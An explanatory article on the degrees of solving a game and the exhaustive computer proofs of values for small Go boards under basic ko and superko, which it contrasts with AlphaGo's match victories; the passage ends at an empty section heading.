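# What it means to solve a game, and why AlphaGo did not solve Go

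## Go, perfect play and the three degrees of a solution

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Go involves no chance or hidden information, so perfect play by both sides always leads to the same result. Game theorists call this result the game-theoretic value, and solving a game means, roughly, proving what that value is. Nobody has solved Go on the standard board, which has 361 points. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) gives exhaustive proofs for boards of up to 30 points, and no one has gone further.

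*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that uses neural networks to guide its search through possible continuations. The networks were trained on expert games and on games the program played against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and in 2016 it won four of five games against Lee Sedol, whom Google called the best Go player of the past decade.

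Beating a champion at a game and proving the game's value are separate goals, and the methods for them can differ substantially, as Heule and Rothkrantz observe in *Solving games*.

### The rules

In *The game of Go*, Tromp and Taylor state the whole game in ten short rules, and Go programmers commonly use some version of them. Every point of the grid is empty or holds a black or a white stone. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. Black starts. To move, a player puts a stone on an empty point and then captures every enemy chain that has no liberty left by taking it off the board. Stones never move otherwise. Tromp and Taylor let a player lose their own chain by filling its last liberty; the Chinese rules forbid this "suicide".

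Captures make repetition possible. In a situation called a ko, Black can capture a single white stone, White could immediately capture the black stone that took it, and the two could go on like this forever. The basic ko rule forbids the immediate recapture that restores the previous position, so the player has to play elsewhere first. Longer cycles can still occur under that rule. The superko rule prevents them by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

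*Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, a University of Alberta teaching note, illustrates superko on a two-by-two board. The points are a1, a2, b1 and b2, and two points are neighbours if they share a letter or a number. Black plays a2, White b2, Black a1, and White b1, capturing both black stones. Black plays a2 again, and White captures that stone by playing a1. If Black played a2 once more, it would capture all three white stones and leave a single black stone on a2. Superko forbids this move because it repeats the position after Black's opening move. Basic ko would allow it, because it does not restore the position before White's last move, and the same six moves could then repeat.

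Black has no other empty point and must pass. A player may pass on any turn, and two passes in a row end the game. White also passes, and the players count the score. Under area scoring, each player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points that only their stones border. White has three stones and one such point, and Black has neither, so White wins by 4.

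The same note has a second small game that shows the difference between the score players reach and the score they could have reached. The board has two rows and three columns. Black holds both points of the middle column, White has one stone in a corner, and the other three points are empty. If both players pass now, Black has two stones and two surrounded points against one white stone, and wins by 3. But Black can capture the white stone by playing the empty point beside it, after which every point on the board belongs to Black. With correct play Black wins by 6, so the value of the position is 6.

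Moving first is an advantage, so the players agree to add a number of points, called komi, to White's score. Komi is 7.5 under Chinese and American rules and 6.5 under Japanese and Korean rules, according to the *go rules comparison matrix* of the Online Go Server. The half point prevents ties.

Such details matter very little in ordinary games, but the choice of rules can change the value a proof establishes. According to the rules documentation of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, Chinese tournaments normally use just a simple ko rule, although the written Chinese rules ban every repetition. Kharma and Schintke found that on the 4×7 board, Black wins all 28 points under the basic-ko conventions of earlier solvers but only 12 under superko. "The value of Go" is therefore shorthand for the value under a stated set of rules. Superko also guarantees that every game ends, since a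 grid of 361 points has only 3^361 colourings (about 10^172) and none may recur. A game that must end has a value that backward reasoning can in principle find.

### Perfect play on a small tree

A game tree shows every way a game could continue from the current position, which is at the top. Each legal move leads down to a new position, and each branch ends when the game does. The rules determine the result at the end of each branch. To find the value of the current position, one works upwards from these results, assuming that each player always chooses their best move. Black maximises the result and White minimises it, so the procedure is called minimax. Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, writes it as nested functions, max(min(max(…))).

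Suppose Black must choose between two moves, A and B. After A, White has ten replies, of which nine lose for White and one wins. After B, White has two replies, and after either one Black has four continuations, of which one wins for Black and three lose. A black win counts as +1 and a white win as −1.

1. After A, White chooses among nine results of +1 and one of −1. White wants the lowest number and picks −1. So A is worth −1: it loses.
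2. After B and either white reply, Black chooses among +1, −1, −1 and −1, and picks +1. So each white reply is worth +1.
3. After B, then, White can only choose between +1 and +1. So B is worth +1: it wins.
4. At the top Black chooses between −1 and +1, and plays B.

The value is +1, a win for Black, but a player who chose by counting endings would pick A, because nine in ten endings under A are good for Black, compared with one in four under B.

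The proof that Black wins uses only two of the tree's eighteen endings. It needs the move B and one winning answer to each of White's two replies. Black's losing continuations are irrelevant, since Black will not play them, and A doesn't need to be examined at all. But the proof fails if it leaves out either of White's replies to B. Heule and Rothkrantz describe the general pattern as an alternation, in which the winner needs some good move against every move of the loser, then some good move against every reply to that, and so on to the end.

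According to Müller, a program that only has to play well can keep its search narrow by dropping bad-looking moves by both sides. But a program that has to solve the game can drop only the winner's inferior moves. It cannot ignore any of the loser's moves, so it must settle a huge number of positions that no sensible player would reach.

Full-board Go has far too many sequences of moves for any computer to search. Silver and colleagues estimate that a position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives 250^150 sequences, or roughly 10^360. (Their figures for chess, 35 moves and a length of 80, give about 10^123.) A search that always looked at the best move first could ignore most of the winner's bad moves, but it would still have to visit on the order of the square root of the number of positions in the full tree, a standard result that Takizawa (2024) restates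 in *Semi-Strongly Solved*. For Go that is about 10^180. Different sequences often lead to the same position, so a clever search could do better, but Silver and colleagues still call exhaustive search infeasible. They start from the same minimax definition of the optimal value and then estimate it.

### Allis's three degrees

"Solved" had no agreed meaning when Victor Allis, a Dutch computer scientist, needed the word for a doctoral thesis on games. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished three senses, taking two of the names from Paul Colley and the third from Donald Michie. Researchers still use them:

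- *Ultra-weakly solved*: someone has determined the game-theoretic value of the initial position.
- *Weakly solved*: someone has determined a strategy for each player that obtains at least the game-theoretic value from the initial position, under reasonable resources.
- *Strongly solved*: someone has determined a strategy for each player that obtains the game-theoretic value from every legal position, again under reasonable resources.

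Tic-tac-toe illustrates the three degrees of solution. With correct play it is a draw, and a person who knows only this has an ultra-weak solution. A weak solution adds a way for each player to avoid losing from the empty grid, but it need not include a way to punish mistakes. Suppose X opens in the top left corner and O answers in the top middle, which is an error. X can now force a win by taking the centre. O has to block in the bottom right, X takes the bottom left, and X then threatens to complete both the left column and a diagonal, of which O can block only one. A player with a weak solution may miss this and only draw, because a weak solution guarantees X no more than a draw from the empty grid. A strong solution also covers the position after O's error, which is a win for X, so a player following it must win from there.

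An ultra-weak solution may not tell a player which moves to make. Allis's example is Hex, a game in which each side tries to connect two opposite edges of a diamond-shaped board. A proof that involves no search establishes that the first player can win on every such board, but it does not show how. Allis therefore reserved the word "solved", used on its own, for games that are at least weakly solved. A program with a weak solution never loses a match in which it plays both sides equally often. Allis added that such a program may show no skill when it has the losing side, because it has no win or draw to defend.

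The definitions of weak and strong solution need the phrase "under reasonable resources" because without it every finite game would count as solved. A short program could, in principle, find a perfect strategy for any such game by trying every legal move, following every game to its end, and working back by minimax. Allis notes that, if resources did not count, one could claim on these grounds that chess was weakly solved, and the same would be true of Go under superko. In practice, the program would never finish calculating its first move. The resources Allis had in mind were a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes of calculation per move.

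Allis argues that a weak solution always contains an ultra-weak one, because the solving system can play one game against itself and the outcome gives the game's value. That works only if the system finishes the game. Without the clause limiting resources, chess would count as weakly solved even though nobody knew whether it was a win or a draw.

The clause makes the definition depend on the date, and Allis conceded that people could argue about what is reasonable. Takizawa prefers to leave resources out of the definition and report separately which computers did the work, how many positions they covered, and what files others can query. In this version the word "determined" excludes the unrun program, since a value that no one has computed is not determined. The two versions give the same result for Go on the standard board, because the exhaustive search is infeasible and no one has done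 it.

Later researchers added further degrees, mostly to deal with opponents who make mistakes. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014), on a board game in which players line up pieces in threes, applies "ultra-strongly solved" to a strategy that improves the chances of getting more than the value from a fallible opponent. Takizawa's semi-strong solution lies between weak and strong. It gives exact values for every position that can arise when one player plays perfectly and the other plays any moves. A player using it can therefore exploit every mistake, but it omits positions that arise only when both players blunder. In Connect Four, it covered 9,074 times fewer positions than the full list. Despite these additions, "solved" still usually means Allis's weak degree, which Müller adopts by default.

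### Every opponent and these opponents

One formula is enough to compare a solution with a match. Call a complete plan for playing a strategy: it fixes a move for every position that might come up. Once Black has a strategy s and White a strategy t, the whole game follows, and u(s, t) is its result, either Black's margin in points or just +1 and −1. The game-theoretic value is

v = max over s of min over t of u(s, t).

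Each of Black's plans has a worst result, the one it gets against the white plan that harms it most, and v is the best of these worst results. Because both players see the whole board, v is the same if White chooses a plan first and Black answers it.

In the tree with moves A and B, Black has 17 strategies. One is to play A, and the other sixteen are to play B with one of four continuations chosen for each of White's two replies. White has 20 strategies, each combining a reply to A with a reply to B. The results fit in a table of 17 rows and 20 columns. The row for A has +1 in eighteen columns and −1 in two. The only row with +1 in every column is B with the right continuation for each reply, and this row is Black's solution.

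A weak solution generally consists of a strategy for each player, with proofs that Black's strategy guarantees a result of at least v and that White's holds it to at most v. The proofs for small Go boards have this form. To show that the 5×6 board is worth 4 points to Black, Kharma and Schintke proved that Black wins with a komi of 3.5 and White wins with a komi of 4.5. Where Black can take the entire board, only the proof for Black is needed, because the margin cannot be larger than the board.

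A match record contains much less information. A program plays some strategy s₀, and the record lists its results u(s₀, t₁), u(s₀, t₂) and so on against the opponents it happened to meet. AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol contributes five such entries, four wins and a loss, as reported in Science News' *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go*. (If the program varies its play from game to game, s₀ changes too, and the record samples several rows of the table.) The result s₀ guarantees is its worst over all opponents, so it cannot be better than any single entry. Each game therefore gives an upper bound on the guarantee, and a loss shows that s₀ guarantees nothing better than a loss from that side of the board. No number of games gives a lower bound, so even an unbroken run of wins leaves the guarantee unknown.

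Suppose a program always plays A. It loses to anyone who finds the one refuting reply, but against opponents who choose among the ten replies at random it has a 59% chance of winning five games out of five. Its record would then be perfect, even though its strategy loses to correct play in a position that Black can win. A weak solution has to work against every opponent, not only the ones the program has faced. Researchers call the gap between a game's value and what a strategy guarantees the strategy's exploitability. Müller explains it, in the case of poker, as how much an opponent can beat you by if they know everything. For the program that plays A, that gap is the full difference between a win and a loss.

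## What mathematical argument shows without any search

### Zermelo's theorem

In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked whether one could define the value of a chess position, and the best move in it, without appealing to an imaginary "perfect player". He considered all the ways play could continue from a position. White can force a win exactly when there is a collection of these continuations in which every one ends in a win for White and, wherever Black could have moved differently, the collection also contains a continuation with that other move. A similar test, using continuations in which White holds out forever, identifies the positions where White can at least draw. If a position fails both tests, Black can force a win. This method does not work backwards from the end of the game, although many authors credit Zermelo with doing so. *Zermelo and the Early History of Game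 Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) translates the paper and corrects some common accounts of it.

Zermelo also claimed that a forced win never takes more moves than the game has positions. He argued that if White met the same position twice on the way to winning, White could have made the later move at the first visit and won sooner. Dénes König, a Hungarian mathematician, noticed a gap in this argument, since Black need not answer the same way at both visits. László Kalmár, another Hungarian, soon repaired the proof and clearly stated what people now call Zermelo's theorem: in every position, either one player can force a win or both can avoid losing.

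Under superko, the legality of a move depends on earlier boards, so the same arrangement of stones can be a win after one history and a loss after another. The theorem still applies in Kalmár's treatment, which allows a position to include the whole history of the game. Superko also forces every game to end, so the number of histories is finite. With a half-point komi, exactly one player can therefore force a win. Raising the komi never helps Black, so the win passes from Black to White at a single point on the komi scale, and this gives the value, as in the proofs for the 5×6 board.

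Go on the 19×19 board therefore has a value, but the theorem does not determine what it is. Zermelo left the same question open for the starting position in chess, and remarked that chess would no longer be a game if someone answered it exactly.

### Nash's argument for Hex

In Hex, Allis's example of an ultra-weak solution, a short argument does identify the winner. The players take turns putting stones on hexagonal cells, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides, and stones never move or leave the board. Bonnet, Jamain and Saffidine (2016), in *On the Complexity of Connection Games*, credit the argument to John Nash. It works on every board with equal sides:

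1. Hex has no draws. Silva (2007) proves this by induction on the size of the board. By Zermelo's theorem, then, one of the players can force a win.
2. Suppose it is the second player. The first player puts a stone anywhere, ignores it, and from then on follows the second player's winning plan, turned round to fit the other pair of sides.
3. If the plan calls for the cell that holds the ignored stone, the first player already has it. They put a new stone anywhere else and ignore that one instead.
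4. An extra stone of one's own never does harm in Hex, so the first player wins. But the second player was supposed to win against everything, which is a contradiction. The first player must be the one who can force a win.

The argument gives no help in choosing a move, because the first player places the opening stone anywhere and then follows a strategy that turns out not to exist. Researchers have had to find winning strategies separately, and by 2015 they had found them only for boards up to 10×10, according to ThatsMaths' *fun and games on a honeycombed rhomboard* (2015).

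The argument also depends on special features of Hex. Bonnet and colleagues tried to extend it to the connection games Havannah, Twixt and Slither, and found that it carried over only to a limited extent.

### Go without komi

In Go, an extra stone can hurt the player who owns it. A group that surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe from capture because the opponent cannot fill both at once. If the group's owner fills one eye, the opponent may be able to capture the whole group. The Hex argument therefore fails at its fourth step. But a Go player may pass, and an opening pass leaves the board unchanged.

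Take Go without komi, and suppose White has a strategy that always wins. Black opens with a pass. White is now to play on an empty board, as Black was, so Black can follow White's supposed strategy with the colours reversed. Go players often give the argument in this form. One did so in reply to *Perfect play* (SiouxDenim, 2008), a forum post suggesting that the first player might lose on the full board even with best play.

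This version skips the case where White answers the pass with another pass, which ends the game before Black has used the stolen strategy. The board is empty, so the score is 0–0 and the game is a draw. If White places a stone instead, Black wins with the stolen strategy. White doesn't win in either case, which contradicts the assumption, so Black can at least draw.

A calculation gives the same result in points. Let s be Black's margin, with perfect play afterwards, if Black opens by placing a stone on the best point. Suppose Black passes instead. White can pass too, for a margin of 0, or can place a stone, which gives White the margin s and Black −s. White picks whichever is worse for Black, so the pass is worth min(0, −s), and the value of the game is

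v = max(s, min(0, −s)).

If s is zero or more, v equals s. If s is negative, the pass is worth 0, so v is 0. So v = max(s, 0), which is never negative.

The calculation assumes that White's position after the pass is Black's opening position with the colours reversed. Under superko, the history of boards must match too. It does under positional superko, the rule described earlier, because that rule depends only on which boards have occurred, and a pass creates no new board. After White's first stone, the boards so far are the empty board and the board with that one stone, just as they would be after an opening stone by Black. A move is therefore legal in one game exactly when the same move with the colours reversed is legal in the other.

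American rules use situational superko, which forbids repeating a board only if the same player is to move. Under this rule, Black's pass does add the empty board with White to move to the history. This makes no difference when the rules ban suicide, because a newly placed stone is always still on the board at the end of the move, so no move can empty the board again.

Kharma and Schintke proved that the 1×13 and 1×17 boards are worth exactly 0, so no argument that works on every board could give a better bound than 0.

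If White gave Black half a point instead of receiving komi, every draw would become a win for Black. Strategy stealing would then prove that Black wins on every board, which would be an ultra-weak solution of Go. Kharma and Schintke's solver took 7.0 billion search steps to prove this on the 1×17 board, though its proof also shows Black how to win. The solver needed 4,757 billion steps to prove that White wins on the same board when White receives the half point, a result that strategy stealing can't prove.

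With a normal komi of 7.5, White can answer Black's pass with a pass and win by 7.5. Even if White plays on, the stolen strategy does not guarantee Black a win, because a strategy that wins for White with komi may lose by as much as 7 points on the board, and White would still receive the komi.

For the 19×19 board, the argument shows only that the value lies between 0 and 361. Black wins at a komi of 6.5 if the value is at least 7, and at 7.5 if it is at least 8, so the bound does not determine the winner at either komi. Learned engines put the fair komi at about 7 under area scoring, but that is an estimate. Without komi, the argument proves that Black can at least draw, but not that Black can win. An ultra-weak solution requires the exact value, so Go remains unsolved even in this sense.

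### The number of positions

The 19×19 board has 3^361 colourings, or about 1.74 × 10^172. The legal positions are the colourings in which every chain has a liberty. The computer scientist John Tromp found their exact number on 20 January 2016, according to MathWorld. It is about 2.08 × 10^170, or 1.2% of the colourings.

The number of possible games is far larger. A two-by-two board has only 81 colourings but 386,356,909,593 possible games, a figure quoted in Slashdot's *Finally Calculated*. For the full board, the American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go* (2016) gives a lower bound of a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.

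The number of Go positions, announced in Tromp (2016), *Number of Go positions computed at last*, rules out one method of solving the game. Nobody could store a table with an entry for every position. Under superko, even that table would be too small, because the value of a position can depend on its history.

The number of legal Go positions does not show that Go is impossible to solve. A weak solution needs to cover only the positions that can arise against one good strategy, and a proof need not list positions at all. Hex on a 19×19 board has about 9 × 10^170 arrangements with equal numbers of black and white stones, or one extra stone for the player who moved first. That is roughly four times the number of legal Go positions, yet Nash's argument proves in a few lines that the first player can force a win.

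### What complexity theory covers

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. To apply it to Go, researchers consider boards of every size n×n and ask for a method that finds the winner from any position. In *GO Is Polynomial-Space Hard* (1980), Lichtenstein and Sipser proved that this problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as difficult as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that such problems have no fast general method, though nobody had proved this when the paper appeared.

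The proof turns logical formulas into Go positions. Each formula asks whether there is a choice of x₁ such that, for every choice of x₂, there is a choice of x₃, and so on, that makes a given statement true. A winning strategy has the same alternating structure. Lichtenstein and Sipser built a position in which Black has almost surrounded a large white group, and the result of the game depends on whether that group survives. Its only way out is a small gap leading into a network of narrow corridors. White chooses the way at some junctions and Black at others, and their choices set the values of the variables. Any other move loses within a few turns. Black can capture the group exactly when the formula is true, so a fast method for deciding who wins a Go position would also quickly decide whether these formulas are true.

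This construction uses no kos. In 1983 J. M. Robson used kos to prove a stronger result, that Go is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules, which allow long cycles. This means Go is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and mathematicians have proved that no method can solve such a problem in time bounded by a fixed power of its size. Robson's result applies only to Japanese rules, as *Go Complexities* notes, but people often quote it as if it covered every version of Go.

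Under superko, the gap between what researchers have proved and what they suspect is wider. According to the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*, the problem is PSPACE-hard and solvable with exponential memory. *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* (Wolfe, 2002) reports Robson's conjecture that it is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. Robson's construction for Japanese rules cannot prove this, because all the changes during play in it happen in kos, and exponential time is enough to solve such positions under superko. Whether ko fights make Go harder than PSPACE under Chinese rules was still an open problem in 2018, according to Tromp in the thread *Paper "Complexity of Go" by Robson*, begun by Castelán Castro (2018). *A Note on Computational Complexity of Kill-all Go* (Zhang, 2019) leaves the matching question open for a variant in which Black tries to capture every white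 stone.

None of these theorems proves that 19×19 Go is infeasible to solve, because they describe how difficulty grows with the size of the board, and the standard board has a fixed size. Lichtenstein and Sipser say that a large table could in principle hold a winning strategy for it. They also acknowledge that their result doesn't directly apply to play from an empty board, since it concerns arbitrary positions, including ones that no sensible game would reach.

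Deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete, meaning PSPACE-hard and itself in PSPACE, but the first player is known to win from the empty board. Even when the winner is known, finding the winning moves can be hard. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (2019) proves that finding a winning strategy is PSPACE-hard in two families of games where a strategy-stealing argument shows who wins.

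The case that full-board Go is too large to solve rests instead on estimates of how much a search would have to cover and on measurements from small boards. Kharma and Schintke found that, on boards with at least two rows, the work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added.

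## Exhaustive proofs on small Go boards

Computers have now proved the value of every Go board with up to 30 points, except for single rows longer than 18 points. Each proof covers every move the losing side could make, so they are weak solutions in Allis's sense.

### One value, two proofs

Searching for a margin in points is awkward because a position can have dozens of different results. A half-point komi reduces the question to whether Black wins or loses. To establish a value v, a solver therefore proves that Black wins at a komi of v − ½ and that White wins at v + ½, as on the 5×6 board.

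Solvers do not need to know v in advance. In *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* (2009), van der Werf and Winands start with a komi near zero and prove a lower bound, then search for an upper bound. If Black wins the second search too, the result is a higher lower bound, and they search again until White wins or Black has the whole board.

### Proof-number search

To force a win, a player needs only one good move on each turn but must have an answer to every reply. Proof-number search, which Allis and two colleagues published in 1994, uses this asymmetry to decide where to look next. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (Čížek, Balko and Schmid, 2025) defines the two numbers that the search assigns to each position. When the aim is to prove that Black wins, the proof number is a lower bound on how many unexamined positions the search must still settle to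 prove it. The disproof number is the same bound for proving that Black does not win.

An unexamined position starts with a proof number and a disproof number of 1. A finished game that Black has won has a proof number of 0 and an infinite disproof number, and one that Black has lost has the reverse. When Black is to move, one winning move is enough, so the position's proof number is the smallest proof number among its moves. Disproving a Black win requires refuting every move, so the position's disproof number is the sum of their disproof numbers. When White is to move, the proof number is the sum and the disproof number is the smallest.

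Suppose that in the earlier tree, where White has ten replies to Black's move A and two to B, the end of the game is too far away for any result to be visible.

1. A and B both start with proof number 1. The search examines A and finds the ten replies. Black would have to win after all of them, so A's proof number rises to 10.
2. B now looks cheaper. The search examines it and finds two replies, which raises B's proof number to 2. That is still far below 10, so the search stays with B.
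3. The search examines one of the two replies and finds four continuations for Black. Black needs only one of them to win, so the proof number after this reply is still 1, and B's is still 2. But White would have to refute all four, so the disproof number after this reply is 4.
4. The disproof number after the other reply is still 1, so that reply is the cheapest place for B to fail. The search goes there next.

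These steps repeat until the starting position has proof number 0, which means Black wins, or disproof number 0, which means White wins. The method finds long sequences of forced moves quickly because each forced move adds little to the count, but it can also waste a lot of time on forcing sequences that fail.

Basic proof-number search keeps the whole examined tree in memory, which soon runs out. In 2002 Ayumu Nagai introduced df-pn, a depth-first version that needs to store only the current line of play and the immediate alternatives along it, and recomputes the rest when necessary.

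### Stored results and safe stones

Different orders of the same moves often lead to the same board, so solvers keep a table of the positions they have settled and look there before searching. In a 2004 doctoral thesis, van der Werf found that solving the 5×5 board without this table meant searching more than a hundred times as many positions. Leaving out the check for rotated and mirrored boards increased the number about sevenfold.

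A solver also has to recognise when a game is effectively over. Human players pass once the outcome is obvious, but a proof must cover an opponent who plays on. In 1976 David Benson published a test that finds stones the opponent can never capture, even if their owner passes for the rest of the game. It starts with all of one player's chains and the regions they enclose. A region counts for a chain if every empty point in it is a liberty of that chain. The test removes any chain with fewer than two such regions, discards the regions that a removed chain helped to enclose, and repeats until nothing changes. The chains that remain are safe because, as with a group with two eyes, the opponent cannot fill two regions at once.

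Van der Werf extended the test to territory where an invader cannot build a living group. The resulting program solved the 5×5 board in 2.7 hours. When it did not recognize safe territory, it had not finished after two days.

### MIGOS

Edward Thorp and William Walden studied boards of up to 3×4 by computer in 1972, and Shinichi Sei and Toshiaki Kawashima solved 4×4 in 2000. Van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk (2003) solved 5×5 with a program called MIGOS ("mini Go solver"). It searches to a fixed depth, skipping moves that cannot affect the result, then repeats the search one move deeper. On a 2.0 GHz Pentium IV, it examined about 1.6 billion positions and proved that Black, opening in the centre, takes all 25 points.

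Other openings on the 5×5 board are much harder to solve. If Black starts at B2, diagonally next to the corner, White wins by one point. MIGOS took days to find that win and even longer to prove that White cannot do better. It also found a mistake in the champion Cho Chikun's five-month magazine series on 5×5 Go, which had more than 200 diagrams.

By 2009 van der Werf and Winands had solved most boards of up to 30 points with an improved solver. On one core of a 3 GHz Intel processor, 5×5 now took 14.3 minutes, while 4×7 took 10.6 days and required searching 363 billion positions. For 5×6 they had to spread one of the two proofs over several machines, and for 3×10 two months of searching produced no upper bound.

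These proofs contradicted the published human analysis of several boards. The table gives Black's winning margin in points. The last column comes from Sanko, a solver that Kharma and Schintke published in October 2026, which applies the superko rule.

| Board | Human analysis | MIGOS, basic ko | Sanko, superko |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×7 | 5 | 21 | 21 |
| 4×6 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4×7 | 4 | 28 | 12 |
| 5×6 | 0 or 2 | 4 | 4 |

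The search of the 3×7 board shows how careful players could be so far off. MIGOS also found the 5-point win fairly quickly, at a depth of 23 moves. Searching deeper brought no improvement until 39 moves, when it found that Black can capture everything. An evaluation can stay the same through many rounds of deeper search and still be wrong, in this case by 16 points on a board with 21.

### What superko does to stored results

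MIGOS obtained these values under a basic ko rule with special conventions for longer cycles. Under superko, a move's legality depends on every earlier board, so stored results become unsafe to reuse. For example, a stored proof that Black wins from some board may rely on a later capture by Black. If the search reaches the same board by a route on which the position this capture would create has already occurred, superko forbids the capture and the proof is invalid on that route. Researchers call this the graph-history interaction problem.

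A solver can safely reuse a result only when all the earlier boards are the same, which leaves it almost nothing to reuse. When Van der Werf applied this restriction on the 4×4 board under situational superko, the solving time rose from 3.3 seconds to 1.1 hours. He concluded in his thesis that superko is impractical for solving and that people can ignore it for most purposes. He argued that a player who wins under basic ko can avoid repetition by playing well, so the basic-ko margin is also guaranteed under superko.

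Randall, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Work Search*, were the first to solve 5×5 under positional superko. Their program checks a stored proof by replaying it on the new route to see whether its moves are still legal. It also replaces proof numbers with an estimate of the total work needed to settle a position. If a position X is lost for the player to move, the search must refute every move, so the estimate is a plain sum over the positions C₀, C₁, … that these moves lead to:

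EW_loss(X) = Σᵢ EW_win(Cᵢ)

If X is won, the search stops at the first winning move it finds, so later moves count only to the extent that the search is likely to reach them:

EW_win(X) = Σᵢ EW_loss(Cᵢ) · WR(C₀) · … · WR(Cᵢ₋₁)

Here WR(C) is the opponent's chance of winning from C, which the program estimates from random games. If the opponent has an 80% chance after the first move and 75% after the second, the third move gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Proof-number search corresponds to the optimistic case where the first move tried always works.

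The researchers ran six processes on a laptop processor, one for each distinct white reply to the centre opening. The proof took 5.25 hours and 2.6 billion positions. Versions of the program without the win rates, or without the estimates of proof size, did not finish within 24 hours.

### Sanko

Replaying a stored proof takes longer as the proof grows. Kharma and Schintke avoid the replay by working out exactly when a proof survives a change of history. On a new route, a stored proof can fail in three ways:

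- The winner needs to create a board that has already occurred on the new route, so the winner's move is illegal.
- Superko banned one of the loser's moves on the old route but allows it on the new one, and the proof contains no answer to it.
- The proof counts on territory where the opponent captured one of the winner's stones earlier on the new route, so the winner might have to repeat a board to remove invaders.

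Kharma and Schintke prove that a stored proof is still valid if the winner never recreates a board from the current line of play and the proof doesn't depend on a ban against one of the loser's moves. The loser repeating a board would do no harm, because the ban on repetition just leaves the loser with one fewer move. Sanko stores a short summary of the boards that the winner creates and compares it with the boards in the current line of play. The summary can produce false alarms, which only slow the search, but it never misses a real conflict. If a proof does depend on a ban against one of the loser's moves, Sanko reuses it only when the earlier boards are exactly the same.

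On the 3×7 board, Sanko needs 112 million expansions, its unit of search effort, when it reuses results across different histories. If it reuses results only for identical histories, it needs 664 billion, about 5,900 times as many. Both searches give the same value.

Superko also affects Benson's test. The test shows that the opponent can't capture a group, but under these rules the owner has to remove any invaders by legal captures before the territory counts. If Black passes on a 3×3 board where the test gives Black all nine points, White can pass too and end the game with a score of 3–3. Sanko therefore uses a stricter test and does not apply it right after the owner passes.

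Solvers normally skip moves in which a player fills their own eye, but on the 1×12 board, Black needs such a move to win at a komi of 1.5. In one proof, Black fills an eye, White captures three stones, and the capture changes which board positions can recur later.

Sanko chooses where to search with df-pn and a small statistical model trained on its own earlier proofs. The model predicts the winner from 14 simple features of a position. Compared with a simpler hand-made rule, it cuts the number of expansions by a factor of 2.8. The predictions only set the order of the search, and proofs decide every result, so a bad prediction slows the search but cannot make a value wrong. Learned guidance had the same role in the solution of Othello.

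The 5×5 results of the three programs are:

| Solver | Ko rule | Computer | Time | Positions or expansions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIGOS, 2003 | basic | Pentium IV, 2.0 GHz | 2.7 hours | 1.6 billion |
| MIGOS, 2009 | basic | one core, 3 GHz | 14.3 minutes | 0.6 billion |
| Expected Work Search, 2024 | superko | laptop, six processes | 5.25 hours | 2.6 billion |
| Sanko, 2026 | superko | server, six threads | 15.7 minutes | 1.4 billion |
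| Sanko, 2026 | superko | server, 192 threads | about 1.5 minutes | 2.0–2.5 billion |

The programs count their work differently, so the last column gives only a rough comparison. The gap between Expected Work Search and Sanko at six threads is a factor of 20, partly because of the faster server. But on a single thread, Sanko solves 4×4 in 0.23 seconds, compared with 13.6 seconds for Expected Work Search. That is a factor of 58, which is more than hardware can explain.

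Kharma and Schintke give the first superko values for 23 boards besides 5×5. Nobody had solved eleven of these under any rules, including 3×10, which is worth 8 points. The 5×6 board is worth 4 points. On the 192-thread machine, the proof for Black took 3.9 hours and the proof for White took 14.8 hours. They split White's proof into ten parts, one for each distinct opening move by Black, counting a pass as a move. Nine of these took between 60 and 238 billion expansions. The tenth, in which Black passes, took only 192 expansions, because White can also pass and win by the komi.

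### Why 4×7 is worth 28 points or 12

Van der Werf and Winands published a line of 31 moves on the 4×7 board that ends with Black owning all 28 points. When Kharma and Schintke replayed it under superko, every move was legal and Black still owned the whole board at the end. However, White has a different reply that was useless under the older rules but causes a problem under superko.

They found the mistake by solving the positions in the published line backwards from the end. Black's move 25, at A3, no longer guarantees Black the whole board. (Letters count columns from the left and numbers count rows from the bottom.) White can cut Black's margin from 28 points to 3 by replying at G2 or C1. Every other reply, including the published one at A2, still loses the whole board.

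The natural way for Black to attack after G2 is as follows:

1. Black plays B1, White C1 and Black A2.
2. White plays A1 and captures a stone in a ko.
3. Black would like to recapture at B1, but this would recreate an earlier board, so it is illegal.
4. Black could lift the ban by changing the board somewhere else. But every such move leaves Black's own group with a single liberty, and White can then capture it.
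5. Black therefore has to pass. White passes too, and the game ends with White's group still on the board.

Step 5 goes differently under the MIGOS rules because a pass lifts the ban on retaking a ko, and two passes right after a ko capture do not end the game. Black passes, retakes the ko, captures White's large group and owns the whole board.

Under superko, Black's best answer to G2 leads to a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other without losing its own group. Black ends with 15 points and White with 12, with one point neutral, so Black wins by 3. With best play from the empty board, Black wins by 12, and the line's opening move, D3, preserves that result. So under superko Black must make a mistake somewhere between the third move and the 25th.

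Van der Werf and Winands warned that White could achieve this kind of survival, which players call moonshine life, on the 3×7 board if Black chose the wrong 31st move. Black can prevent it there and still win all 21 points, but on 4×7 Black can't prevent it without giving up most of the margin. The 4×7 result refutes the thesis's claim that a win under basic ko always carries over to superko. The claim gave the right answer for 5×5, but the proof came from Randall and colleagues' search.

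### How fast the work grows

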